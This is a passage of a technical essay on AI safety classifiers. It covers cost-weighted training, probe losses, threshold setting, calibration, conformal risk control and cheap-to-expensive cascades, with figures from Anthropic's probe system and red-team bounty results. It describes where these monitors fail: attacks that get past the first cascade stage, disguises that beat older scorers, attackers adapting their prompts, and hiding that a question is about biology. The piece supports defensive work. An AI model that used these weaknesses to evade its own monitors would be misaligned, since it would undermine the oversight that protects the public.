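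Ranking scorers is even harder with more than two outcomes. A scorer that separates harmless, biological and cybersecurity requests gives three probabilities instead of one. Gans extends his argument to such scorers in an appendix, but two of them are less likely to be comparable. Ranking is also harder if the routing rule uses facts from outside the scorer, such as the type of account. The unweighted scorer could be more informative overall but less informative about verified researchers, so the theorem would have to hold within each type of account.

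A company can test its own scorers for contraction. It calibrates the weighted and unweighted scorers, then averages the amount by which each scorer's probabilities exceed a cutoff, counting the excess as zero for any probability below it. It repeats this at a range of cutoffs. If Gans is right, the unweighted scorer's average is at least as high at every cutoff. If the weighted scorer's average is higher at some cutoffs and lower at others, contraction is the wrong description of how the two scorers differ.

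Like log loss, the Brier loss is strictly proper. It squares the gap between the score and the outcome. At the same scale, it rewards fine distinctions about a tenth as much as log loss does at a probability of 0.05, and half as much at 0.5. Gans's model therefore favours log loss, although rescaling the losses can reverse this result too.

### The experiments

Autor and colleagues used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one of 14 diseases or with no finding, and trained DenseNet-121, a 121-layer image network. They also trained ViT-B/16, a transformer with 86 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. In most tests, one class had 99 times the weight of any other. In another X-ray test, each class had a weight based on its rarity.

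The study compared two methods, with five training runs of each. Weighted training used the weighted loss to train the network. The alternative trained it on ordinary log loss and applied the weighting formula to its predictions afterwards. The researchers judged both methods by the weighted loss, where lower is better, and by utility, which credits each correct classification according to the weight of its class.

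| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
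| X-ray classes weighted by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the weights afterwards gave a lower average loss in all seven tests. In every test except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. The gains in utility were smaller, at most about 6%, and two tests were ties. The adjustment was necessary, since on pneumonia the networks trained without weights did worse than the weighted ones until the researchers corrected their predictions.

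These results show that weighted training can do worse even on the weighted loss, but they don't prove that Gans's mechanism is the cause. Pneumonia made up about 0.3% of the training images, or roughly 190 X-rays, and with a weight of 99 these carried nearly a quarter of the total weight. Training that puts so much weight on so few examples may give noisier estimates. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise, and object that unweighted training should then do better even without correction. Their objection doesn't seem decisive, because uncorrected predictions leave out the weights and would score badly on a weighted loss however much the network had learned.

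The tests also differ from safety scoring in that they use images and at least ten classes, whereas Gans's main theorem is about two. Three of the four researchers had earlier trained networks to separate pneumonia from everything else, and found an effect in the same direction that was statistically significant but economically small. That earlier test is closer to a scorer that gives a single p. Charles Elkan also conjectured in 2001 that it would make little difference whether costs went into training or into the decision.

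Leaving the loss unweighted probably makes an ordinary yes/no scorer only slightly more accurate. The stronger reason to leave it unweighted is that a company can change the error costs later without wondering what the old weights stopped the scorer from learning.

### When people have to read the scores

Gans's theorem assumes that whoever receives the scores can apply the best threshold without effort. This is easy for software but may not be for people. In a 2023 study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, which Gans cites, radiologists received probabilities from an AI system and were told that these probabilities were well calibrated. Many still overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own.

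He therefore adds a cost of attention. A reviewer can ignore the scores and act on the overall rate of violations, or read the scores at a cost proportional to the information they contain. Suppose the threshold is still 0.08 and a scorer gives four equally common scores, 0.01, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60. Without the scores, the reviewer's best choice is to block everything, at an average cost of 6.32. With them, the average cost is 3.32, a saving of 3.00. A coarser scorer that gives only 0.02 and 0.40 leads to the same decisions and therefore the same saving.

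The detailed scores contain 0.173 nats of information (units like bits), and the coarse ones contain 0.128. If attention costs 20 per nat, reading the detailed scores costs 3.46, which is more than they save, so the reviewer ignores them. Reading the coarse scores costs 2.57, which is less than they save, so the reviewer uses them and makes better decisions.

Even when reviewers would use either scorer, the coarser one can be better because it saves some reading, though it causes some extra decision errors. It is better if the cost of attention per unit of information is higher than the cost of the extra errors divided by the information saved. Cost-weighted training can produce such a scorer because it contracts the probabilities, but it may merge the wrong cases. In the earlier example, the scorer with outputs of 0.03 and 0.07 did not reduce the cost of errors, so no reviewer should give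 it any attention.

The company can also simplify the scores without retraining. It could keep the detailed scorer and show reviewers two risk bands, "low" for 0.01 and 0.03 and "high" for 0.20 and 0.60. If the threshold later rose to 0.30, the company could move 0.20 into "low". A scorer trained to give only 0.02 and 0.40 couldn't separate the 0.20 cases from the 0.60 cases. Gans suggests this remedy and acknowledges that his reversal depends on people having no easy way to simplify the scores. He doesn't test whether reviewers use bands well, but bands are easy to set up, so a company should probably try them before it weights the loss.

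### A probe loss that the theorem doesn't cover

Cunningham and colleagues got better results from their probe when they weighted the loss. Like the earlier output scorers, the probe gives a score after every token but is trained on one label per exchange.

Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless explanation of a toxin, but only one goes on to describe how to purify it. That exchange is labelled 1 and the other 0. Ordinary log loss, applied at every token, pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. This is correct as a forecast, because half of the exchanges that begin this way end in a violation. But nothing harmful has appeared yet, and a system that acted on the score would stop both answers.

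The researchers wanted the probe to give low scores until harm appears. They first smooth the raw scores, the numbers that σ turns into probabilities, by averaging them over the latest 16 tokens. If z̄_t is the average at position t, the loss is

L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_t′/τ),

where BCE is the log loss and both sums run over the positions in the exchange. The weights w_t add to one and are largest where the probe is most confident of harm. A small τ concentrates the loss on those positions, and a very large τ weights all positions equally. The researchers used τ = 1.

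If a harmful exchange has 100 positions, with z̄_t at −4 for the first half and 3 for the second, equal weights give a loss of 2.03, almost all of it from the harmless opening. Softmax weights (the w_t above) give a loss of 0.05, so training does little to raise the early scores. If a harmless exchange has z̄_t at −4 for 99 positions and 3 for one, equal weights give a loss of 0.05 and softmax weights give 2.80. This heavy penalty suits a streaming system, in which one false alarm is enough to stop an answer. Weighting by confidence in either direction wouldn't work, because it would penalise the probe for confidently scoring a harmless opening as harmless.

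Smoothing reduces the effect of isolated spikes. If one token has a raw score of 20 and the other 15 have −4, the average is −2.5, which still indicates a harmless exchange. When the probe is in use, the researchers replace the 16-token average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the software needs to store only one number for it.

They tested the changes on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with each probe's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Either change alone reduced the number of attacks the probe let through, and both together reduced it the most. The combination also did better than two losses that Sharma and colleagues had proposed, both based on the highest score so far. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. The final probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. However, the attacks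 were a fixed set, so attackers had no chance to adapt to the new probe.

All of this is consistent with Gans's theorem, which compares ways of training a scorer to estimate one probability for one outcome. The probe makes a series of predictions, and early in an exchange its label differs from what the system needs to detect. The softmax weights also depend on the probe's scores across the whole exchange, while Gans assumes a loss that depends only on a single score and its outcome. If the researchers had a label for every token showing whether harm had appeared yet, they could use unweighted log loss and his argument would be relevant again. Such labels would be expensive, and people might disagree about the exact token at which an answer becomes harmful.

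Cunningham and colleagues still set the threshold after training. But the softmax-weighted loss isn't strictly proper, so the company can't assume that the probe's scores are calibrated. It would have to check the scores against labelled exchanges before applying the two-action rule.

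## How is a threshold set when violations are rare?

Companies usually set the threshold by deciding what share of harmless traffic they are willing to flag. They could also start from how bad each kind of error is and use the two-action rule, but that rule requires p to be accurate for real traffic. When violations are rare, a scorer's output can be a thousand times too high.

Suppose a system handles a million exchanges, and 100 of them break the policy. Its scorer catches 95% of violations and flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges. It therefore flags 95 violations and about 1,000 harmless exchanges, so under 9% of its flags are correct. Harmless exchanges outnumber violations 9,999 to 1, so even a 0.1% error rate on them produces about ten false flags for every violation.

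Catching more violations barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If the scorer caught all 100, that share would be 9.1%. Halving the false positives instead would raise it to 16%.

Many scorers flag far more than 0.1% of harmless text. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes a test in which Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and blocked 9% of harmless cases. At those rates, it would flag about 90,000 harmless exchanges in the million, and fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than the test cases, but it would have to be far easier to change this result substantially.

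A low share of correct flags doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong. For example, the flagged exchanges could have an average p of 0.09 even if the threshold is correctly set at 0.02. To check the threshold, the company needs to know p for the exchanges just above it, which the average doesn't show.

### Correcting for the training mix

A scorer's output reflects the share of violations in its training data. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trained a scorer called LLaDA-Guard on 40,000 examples, half of them harmful. If a scorer trained on such a mix gives an exchange 0.9, that may be the right probability for the mix, but it is far too high for traffic in which one exchange in 10,000 is a violation. The correction, which follows from Bayes' rule, takes four steps:

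1. Turn the score into odds. A score of 0.9 is 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1.
2. Divide by the odds of a violation in the training data. These are 1 to 1, so the result is still 9. Text like this is nine times as common among violations as among harmless exchanges.
3. Multiply by the odds of a violation in real traffic, 1 to 9,999. This gives 9/9,999, or about 0.0009.
4. Turn the odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus themselves. The answer is still about 0.0009.

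In general, if s is the score, a is the share of violations in training and b is the share in real traffic,

p/(1 − p) = s/(1 − s) × (1 − a)/a × b/(1 − b).

With these rates, an exchange must score 0.995 to have a p of 0.02 and 0.9999 to have a p of 0.5, so all the important decisions involve scores at the very top of the scale.

The correction assumes that only the proportion of violations differs between training and real use. In practice, the harmless examples in training are often close to forbidden topics, while most real users ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets. The company also has to know the real rate of violations, and Lek and colleagues point out that it often doesn't. If the rate were one in 1,000, a score of 0.9 would correspond to a 0.009 probability of a violation, ten times the probability at a rate of one in 10,000.

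Even the rate of positive examples in the training data can be unclear. *Shieldstral* (2026) trained a scorer on about 54 million examples and duplicated the positive ones because its method produced too many negatives. Using k copies of each positive example multiplies the training odds of a positive by k, as weighting its loss by k would.

### Costs, budgets and defaults

The table compares three ways of choosing the threshold.

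| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error costs | Probabilities calibrated for real traffic | p is accurate near the threshold | Whoever sets the costs |
| Budget of false positives | A large sample of harmless traffic | The sample resembles real traffic | Whoever sets the budget |
| Default of 0.5 | Nothing | Calibrated probabilities and equal error costs | Nobody directly, though the training mix has a large effect |

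Anthropic's researchers set a budget for the share of conversations a classifier may flag, usually the 0.1% of WildChat that Cunningham and colleagues allowed. To apply the same budget to 100,000 harmless conversations, a company would sort them by classifier score and put the threshold at the 100th highest. The scores don't have to be probabilities, because only their order matters. A small sample makes the threshold unreliable. With 10,000 conversations, it would depend on only ten of them, and the true flag rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

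The sample also has to resemble the company's own traffic. Two of Anthropic's systems had the same budget on WildChat but refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. An overall budget also may not show who gets the false positives. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external scorers did, although all of them had the same budget on WildChat.

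A budget doesn't limit misses, so the company has to measure those separately, for example by red-teaming. The budget also implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false positive, even if nobody has made that judgement. If exchanges just above the threshold have a p of 0.001, the company is acting as if a miss were 999 times as bad as a false positive. It should calculate this ratio and decide whether it agrees.

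A default threshold of 0.5, which Shieldstral uses, is hard to defend when violations are rare. Lek and colleagues also use 0.5 to compare scorers, because the real violation rate is often unknown and the scorers were trained on mixtures with different rates. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but the same facts are reasons not to trust 0.5 in a live system. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Qwen3Guard 4B ranked prompts better than LLaDA-Guard, with an average precision across all thresholds of 91 against 85, but did worse at the 0.5 cutoff, with an F1 of 69 against 78.

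Scorers that do well at a threshold of 0.5 can also miss most violations when few false positives are allowed. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason in writing before classifying text. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught an average of 77% of violations across nine test sets and flagged 15% of harmless examples. When the researchers raised the threshold to allow only 1% false positives, it caught 14% of violations. A version that answered without reasoning caught 40% at the same false positive rate, even though reasoning had improved overall accuracy.

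The researchers explain this by showing that reasoning pushes scores towards 0 and 1. In one example, the score of a harmless request rose from 0.09 to 0.99 as the model reasoned. Such mistakes score as high as real violations, so raising the threshold can't remove them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports the same problem in a scorer for text and images. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were at 0 or 1, and with false positives limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of violations it catches. That limit is still ten times as high as Anthropic's.

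Chegini and colleagues kept the strengths of both versions by combining their scores. Asking the model to state its confidence in words worked poorly compared with reading the probabilities of its output tokens. On several test sets, the stated confidence caught no violations at a 1% false positive rate.

### Measuring calibration

A company that sets its threshold by weighing the harm from each kind of error has to check that its scores are accurate probabilities. Researchers usually do this with a reliability curve. They group exchanges by score and plot each group's average score against the share of its exchanges that they find to be violations. If the scorer is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

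Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a common version that measures confidence in whichever label the scorer chose, so a score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence that the exchange is harmless. Suppose a scorer averages 97% confidence on 800 exchanges and gets 90% of them right, and averages 70% confidence on another 200 and gets 65% right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5, or 6.6%.

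ECE can be very misleading when violations are rare. If one exchange in 10,000 is a violation, a useless scorer that gives every exchange a zero has an ECE of 0.01%. The company should instead check calibration in the score groups near its threshold. A random sample of 10,000 exchanges would contain only about one violation, so the company can label a much larger share of the high-scoring exchanges than of the rest, then weight the results to match real traffic.

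ECE can also hide very confident mistakes. In tests by Lek and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 had an ECE of 12.7%, not much worse than Llama Guard 3's 9.5%. But its average log loss, which penalizes confident errors heavily, was 1.69, compared with 0.47 for Llama Guard 3.

### How well calibrated are current scorers?

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine open scorers on 12 benchmarks and found most of them overconfident. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for answers, and the researchers consider anything above 10% poor. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 but an ECE of 34.9%, so a scorer can classify well and still give unreliable probabilities.

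The newer results are only somewhat better. Lek and colleagues compared 13 scorers in 2026, and their own, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average ECE. Most scorers predict the label from the text, while LLaDA-Guard compares how well the text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe". For some of the scorers, the table gives the average over seven test sets and the result on one of them, PHTest. Lek and colleagues used only the harmless prompts from PHTest, which look dangerous but aren't, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

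| Scorer | Average ECE | ECE on harmless prompts from PHTest |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 23.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 23.5% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 19.8% | 6.4% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 65.4% |

Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so the last column, which covers harmless prompts, may matter more than the average. LLaDA-Guard doesn't lead in that column. However, a scorer can do well on harmless prompts by flagging very little. ShieldGemma 2B has the best figure in the column but an average F1 of only 35 on the six test sets that include violations.

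Good calibration on one kind of text may not carry over to another. *UniGuard* (2026) reports an ECE of 35% for Qwen3Guard 4B on ATBench, a test involving AI agents, and 38% on PolicyGuardBench. The same scorer averaged 14% in the tests by Lek and colleagues.

### Repairing the probabilities

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by a single number, T, before applying σ. The company chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples. If T is 2, a raw score of 4 becomes 2, and the probability drops from 0.98 to 0.88. Na used this method to cut the ECE of a non-reasoning scorer from 4.3% to 1.5%.

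Temperature scaling can't correct for rare violations by itself. A raw score of zero stays at zero whatever T is, so a probability of 0.5 never changes. The odds correction shifts every raw score by the same amount, about −9.2 when the share of violations goes from half to one in 10,000. Platt scaling can make both adjustments, because it multiplies the raw score by one fitted number and adds another. But if a company fits it to a balanced test set, the resulting probabilities will apply to that even mix, and the company will still have to correct the odds.

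Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling was more useful for scoring answers and contextual calibration was more useful for scoring requests. Contextual calibration estimates a scorer's bias from an input with no meaningful content, then removes that bias. It needs no labelled examples, but it can't be used to estimate how common violations are.

A scorer's calibration can improve greatly without changing which exchanges it gets right. Removing UniGuard's calibration step raised its expected calibration error (ECE) by 18 to 28 points on three benchmarks but hardly changed its F1.

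### A separate estimate for each verdict

If a scorer wrongly passes an exchange, the error is a miss, and if it wrongly flags one, the error is a false positive. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) uses this distinction to correct existing scorers without retraining them. Sandoval and Topcu train one probe on the scorer's activations for exchanges it passed and another for exchanges it flagged. The training labels come from a language model that applied the company's own policy, and each probe estimates the probability that the scorer's verdict agrees with that policy. If the estimate is below 0.5, the system reverses the verdict.

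A single calibration curve can't be accurate for both verdicts if their error rates differ at the same probe score. Suppose the scorer passed 90% of the exchanges with a particular probe score and flagged the other 10%. Its verdict was correct for 95% of the exchanges it passed and 60% of those it flagged. A single curve would estimate a 0.915 probability of a correct verdict for all of them. That is only 0.035 too low for the passed exchanges, but 0.315 too high for the flagged ones. The smaller group gets the larger error, and when violations are rare, the flagged exchanges are usually the smaller group.

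In the experiments, however, separate curves made almost no difference once each verdict had its own probe. The separate probes produced nearly all the gain in agreement with the policy over a shared probe, which was 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points. The final estimates were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 1.1% to 1.4%. The table shows each scorer before and after correction.

| Scorer and test set | Agreement with the policy | Misses recovered | Harmless exchanges flagged |
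|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

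These gains depend on test sets in which violations are common. With one violation in 10,000, agreement would almost equal the share of harmless exchanges that the system passes. At the first set of rates for Beaver, agreement would fall from 98.2% to 91.2%. A company would therefore have to recalibrate the probes to its own traffic before letting them reverse verdicts. It would also need access to the scorer's activations, which a scorer offered only through an online service doesn't provide.

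### Exchanges and sessions

A budget also needs a unit, such as the exchange or the session. Anthropic reports a flag rate of 0.05% per exchange for its latest system in production. At that rate, a session of 100 independent exchanges has a 1 − 0.9995^100 chance of at least one flag, or about 4.9%. To keep the rate per session at 0.1%, the company would have to flag only about 0.001% of exchanges.

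Real exchanges aren't independent. A biologist who triggers one false positive will probably trigger more, because the next question is about the same subject. If each affected session had five flags on average, only 1% of sessions would be affected. The company should therefore count affected sessions directly.

Repetition also helps attackers. If a scorer catches 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about an even chance of getting past it at least once in 14 tries.

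### Conformal risk control

A company may prefer to set a limit on misses. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold from labelled examples so that the expected rate of some error stays below a limit, α. It works even if the scores are badly calibrated. The company scores n known violations and picks the highest threshold for which

(violations below the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

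The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next violation will be a miss. With 199 violations and an α of 5%, up to nine of them can fall below the threshold.

When violations are rare, it matters which error rate the company limits. *CORA* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents that operate phones, suggests a limit such as 1% on the share of automatic actions that cause harm. If only one exchange in 10,000 breaks the policy, a chatbot would meet that limit by letting everything through. The company should therefore measure misses as a share of violations, as *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does.

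The guarantee holds on average over the sets of examples the company might have collected, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that misses too many violations. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter guarantee that keeps the true miss rate below α for all but a small fraction of possible sets. It requires a lower threshold and usually more data. If the threshold must catch every known violation, 19 known violations are enough to guarantee an average miss rate of at most 5%, but 59 are needed for 95% confidence that the true miss rate is at most 5%.

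The standard method also requires an error that can only grow as the threshold rises. Misses meet this requirement, but the share of flags that are wrong can rise or fall. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that the guarantee can fail badly when the requirement isn't met, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to these cases.

A more serious problem for safety is that the method assumes exchangeability, meaning that future violations must resemble the calibration examples as closely as if they had all been shuffled together. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) acknowledges that this may not hold in practice. A company would have to label about two million random exchanges to find 199 real violations, so it will probably use red-team attacks instead, which may differ from real ones. Attackers also adapt by dropping prompts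 that fail and reusing those that work, and the guarantee does not cover how often their new prompts will get through.

Sandoval and Topcu use their probes to detect changes in traffic without new labels. They fed Llama Guard 3 increasing amounts of material from a category they had excluded from the probes' training. Their monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but by then the new material made up a median of 11.5% of the traffic. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with no change. After a real alarm, retraining the probes on a median of 600 new labels restored the earlier performance in 79 of 100 cases. A jailbreak that appears in one exchange in 10,000 would probably never trigger the alarm, so a company would have to find it in other ways, such as red-teaming.

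## How do cheap and expensive scorers share the work?

In a cascade, a cheap scorer reads all the traffic and escalates anything suspicious to a more accurate, more expensive scorer, which makes the decision. Anthropic and OpenAI both use cascades, and Google DeepMind has tested them for Gemini. Anthropic's latest cascade costs about a fortieth as much to run as the single scorer it started from. The evidence that it is also harder to attack is much weaker.

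### Why the first scorer can flag so much

When a system uses only one scorer, each false positive blocks a harmless exchange. The company has to set a high threshold to keep these rare, and a scorer that uses little compute misses many violations at a high threshold. In a cascade, a false positive from the first scorer only adds the computation for a second check.

Suppose a million exchanges include 100 violations, and a cheap scorer catches 99 of them while flagging 10% of all traffic. Refusing everything it flags would block almost 100,000 harmless exchanges. The system could instead send the flagged exchanges to an expensive scorer that, working alone, would catch 95 violations and flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges. This cascade blocks only what both scorers flag, so it blocks at most the roughly 1,000 harmless exchanges that the expensive scorer would flag alone. It catches at least 94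 violations, because the cheap scorer missed only one.

If the two scorers have recall r1 and r2, the cascade's recall is at least r1 + r2 − 1 and at most the smaller of the two. The first scorer can therefore be quite imprecise as long as it misses almost no attacks. Cunningham and colleagues accordingly set the first scorer's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, and the second's to flag 0.1% of WildChat if used alone.

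The second scorer never checks what the first one lets through, so an attacker who gets past the first scorer gets past the whole cascade. Even if the first scorer has high recall on old attacks, it may miss new ones.

### What a cascade costs

If the first scorer costs c1 per exchange, the second costs c2, and the system escalates a share e of the traffic, the average cost per exchange is

c1 + e · c2.

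In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first scorer was about a third of the size and cost of the second, and the system escalated about 10% of traffic. With c2 set to 1, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, or 43% of the cost of running the second scorer on everything. The first scorer accounts for 77% of that total because it runs on every exchange.

Halving the share of escalated traffic would save a further 0.05, while halving the price of the first scorer would save 0.17.

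The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the earlier single exchange scorer. Most of that saving came from the new second scorer and its more efficient software pipeline, which together used about three times less compute than the old exchange scorer. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. This is somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula gives, and the reason for the gap isn't clear.

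### How Anthropic moved from two text scorers to a probe

Anthropic's original input and output scorers, from 2025, did not use a cascade. According to Anthropic, together they increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

In work published in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the pair with the exchange scorer. They then built the cascade of two exchange scorers. Finally, they replaced the first scorer in the cascade with a probe, which nearly eliminated the largest part of the computation.

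In the researchers' worked example, which uses Google's open Gemma models, a probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter scorer needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. When the researchers set every scorer to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, their probe stopped more of the recorded attacks than the smaller text scorer did, and nearly as many as the larger one.

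In the final system, if the probe's score passes a threshold while the generator is writing, the software sends the exchange to a text scorer fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The software then averages the two raw scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_text.

Suppose the probe's raw score is 2 and the text scorer's is −3. Their weighted average is −0.25, which σ converts to a probability of 0.44, whereas the text scorer alone would give 0.05. In an ordinary cascade, the first score is used only to decide whether to escalate, but here the probe's score also affects the final probability.

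In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it. Refusing every exchange the probe escalated would have produced about 110 times as many refusals as refusing only those the full system flagged.

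The reported compute savings fit the formula. With a probe that uses almost no compute, average compute is about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report a roughly eightfold reduction. Compared with the single exchange scorer, the reduction is about fortyfold. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the original system to 0.05% in the final one. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old pair for their own tests, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and two intermediate systems refused 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the final system. These figures come from different models and periods, so the small differences may not mean much. The clear benefit of the probe is that it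 uses less compute.

### Why a probe and a text scorer complement each other

Combining two scorers helps most when they make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but the full 10% do when they miss the same ones.

Cunningham and colleagues compared how pairs of scorers ranked the same jailbreak attempts. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scorers put the attempts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The probe's correlation with the larger text scorer was lower than the correlation between the two text scorers. All three were trained on the same exchanges, so the difference probably comes from their inputs, which are text for the two text scorers and the generator's activations for the probe.

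Averaging the probe's raw score with the larger text scorer's stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also did better than averaging the two text scorers, which takes more compute and brought only a modest gain. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks on which they reported the results, which biases the pairs' results upward. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger text scorer, so the bias probably had little effect on the main finding.

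Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate what a model writes more easily than its internal activations. The lower correlation shows only that the attacks that fool the probe differ from those that fool the text scorers, not that the probe is harder to fool.

OpenAI applies the same idea to its generator, GPT-6 Astra. According to the system card, OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to make their failures less correlated.

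### What the red-teaming found

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack all four systems. The table shows the number of high-risk attacks, meaning those that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions. The 95% intervals are calculated from these counts, assuming that findings occur independently at a constant rate.

| System | Generator guarded | Cost of scoring (old pair = 100) | High-risk attacks | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
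|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output scorers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange scorer | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Cascade of text scorers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and text scorer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single high-risk attack, so the result is consistent with either a large improvement or none. The interval for the rate overlaps the old pair's almost completely. At the old pair's rate, testers would find an average of about 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time.

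Pooling the results for the three newer systems gives somewhat better evidence. Testers found eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries against them, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the old pair. If the underlying rates were equal, a difference this large in favour of the newer systems would occur by chance just under 5% of the time. All three score the request and the answer together, so this result supports exchange scoring more than the cascade or the probe. The counts suggest that the cascade saved a lot of money without an obvious loss of robustness.

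Even this comparison is rough, because the generators differ and a newer one may refuse more attacks by itself. One tester may also send thousands of related queries, so the findings aren't fully independent.

Anthropic also changed the rules of the bounty for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the marking criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably helped attackers. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from submitting an attack that worked on six of the eight, even though it would have counted as high-risk.

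Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak, here meaning an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions, against either cascade. More than half a million queries had produced no universal jailbreak against the cascade of text scorers, but experts working outside the bounty found some using automated tools and a lot of effort. Finding none in 198,000 queries to the final system, over an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

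A successful attack can also make the generator less useful. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises that had worked against the old pair to GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one and 32% with the other. The loss depends on the disguise, and attackers can look for ones that reduce accuracy less.

### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

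The first scorer in OpenAI's cascade checks whether a message is about a particular subject, whereas Anthropic's checks for signs of an attack. In GPT-5 the subject was biology, so the scorer sent the reasoning model a student's question about cell division as well as a request for help making a weapon.

The share of traffic that OpenAI escalates therefore depends largely on how many people ask about biology, and the company can't reduce it much by raising a threshold. In return, an attacker has to hide that a dangerous question is about biology to get past the first stage, and making the question look innocent isn't enough.

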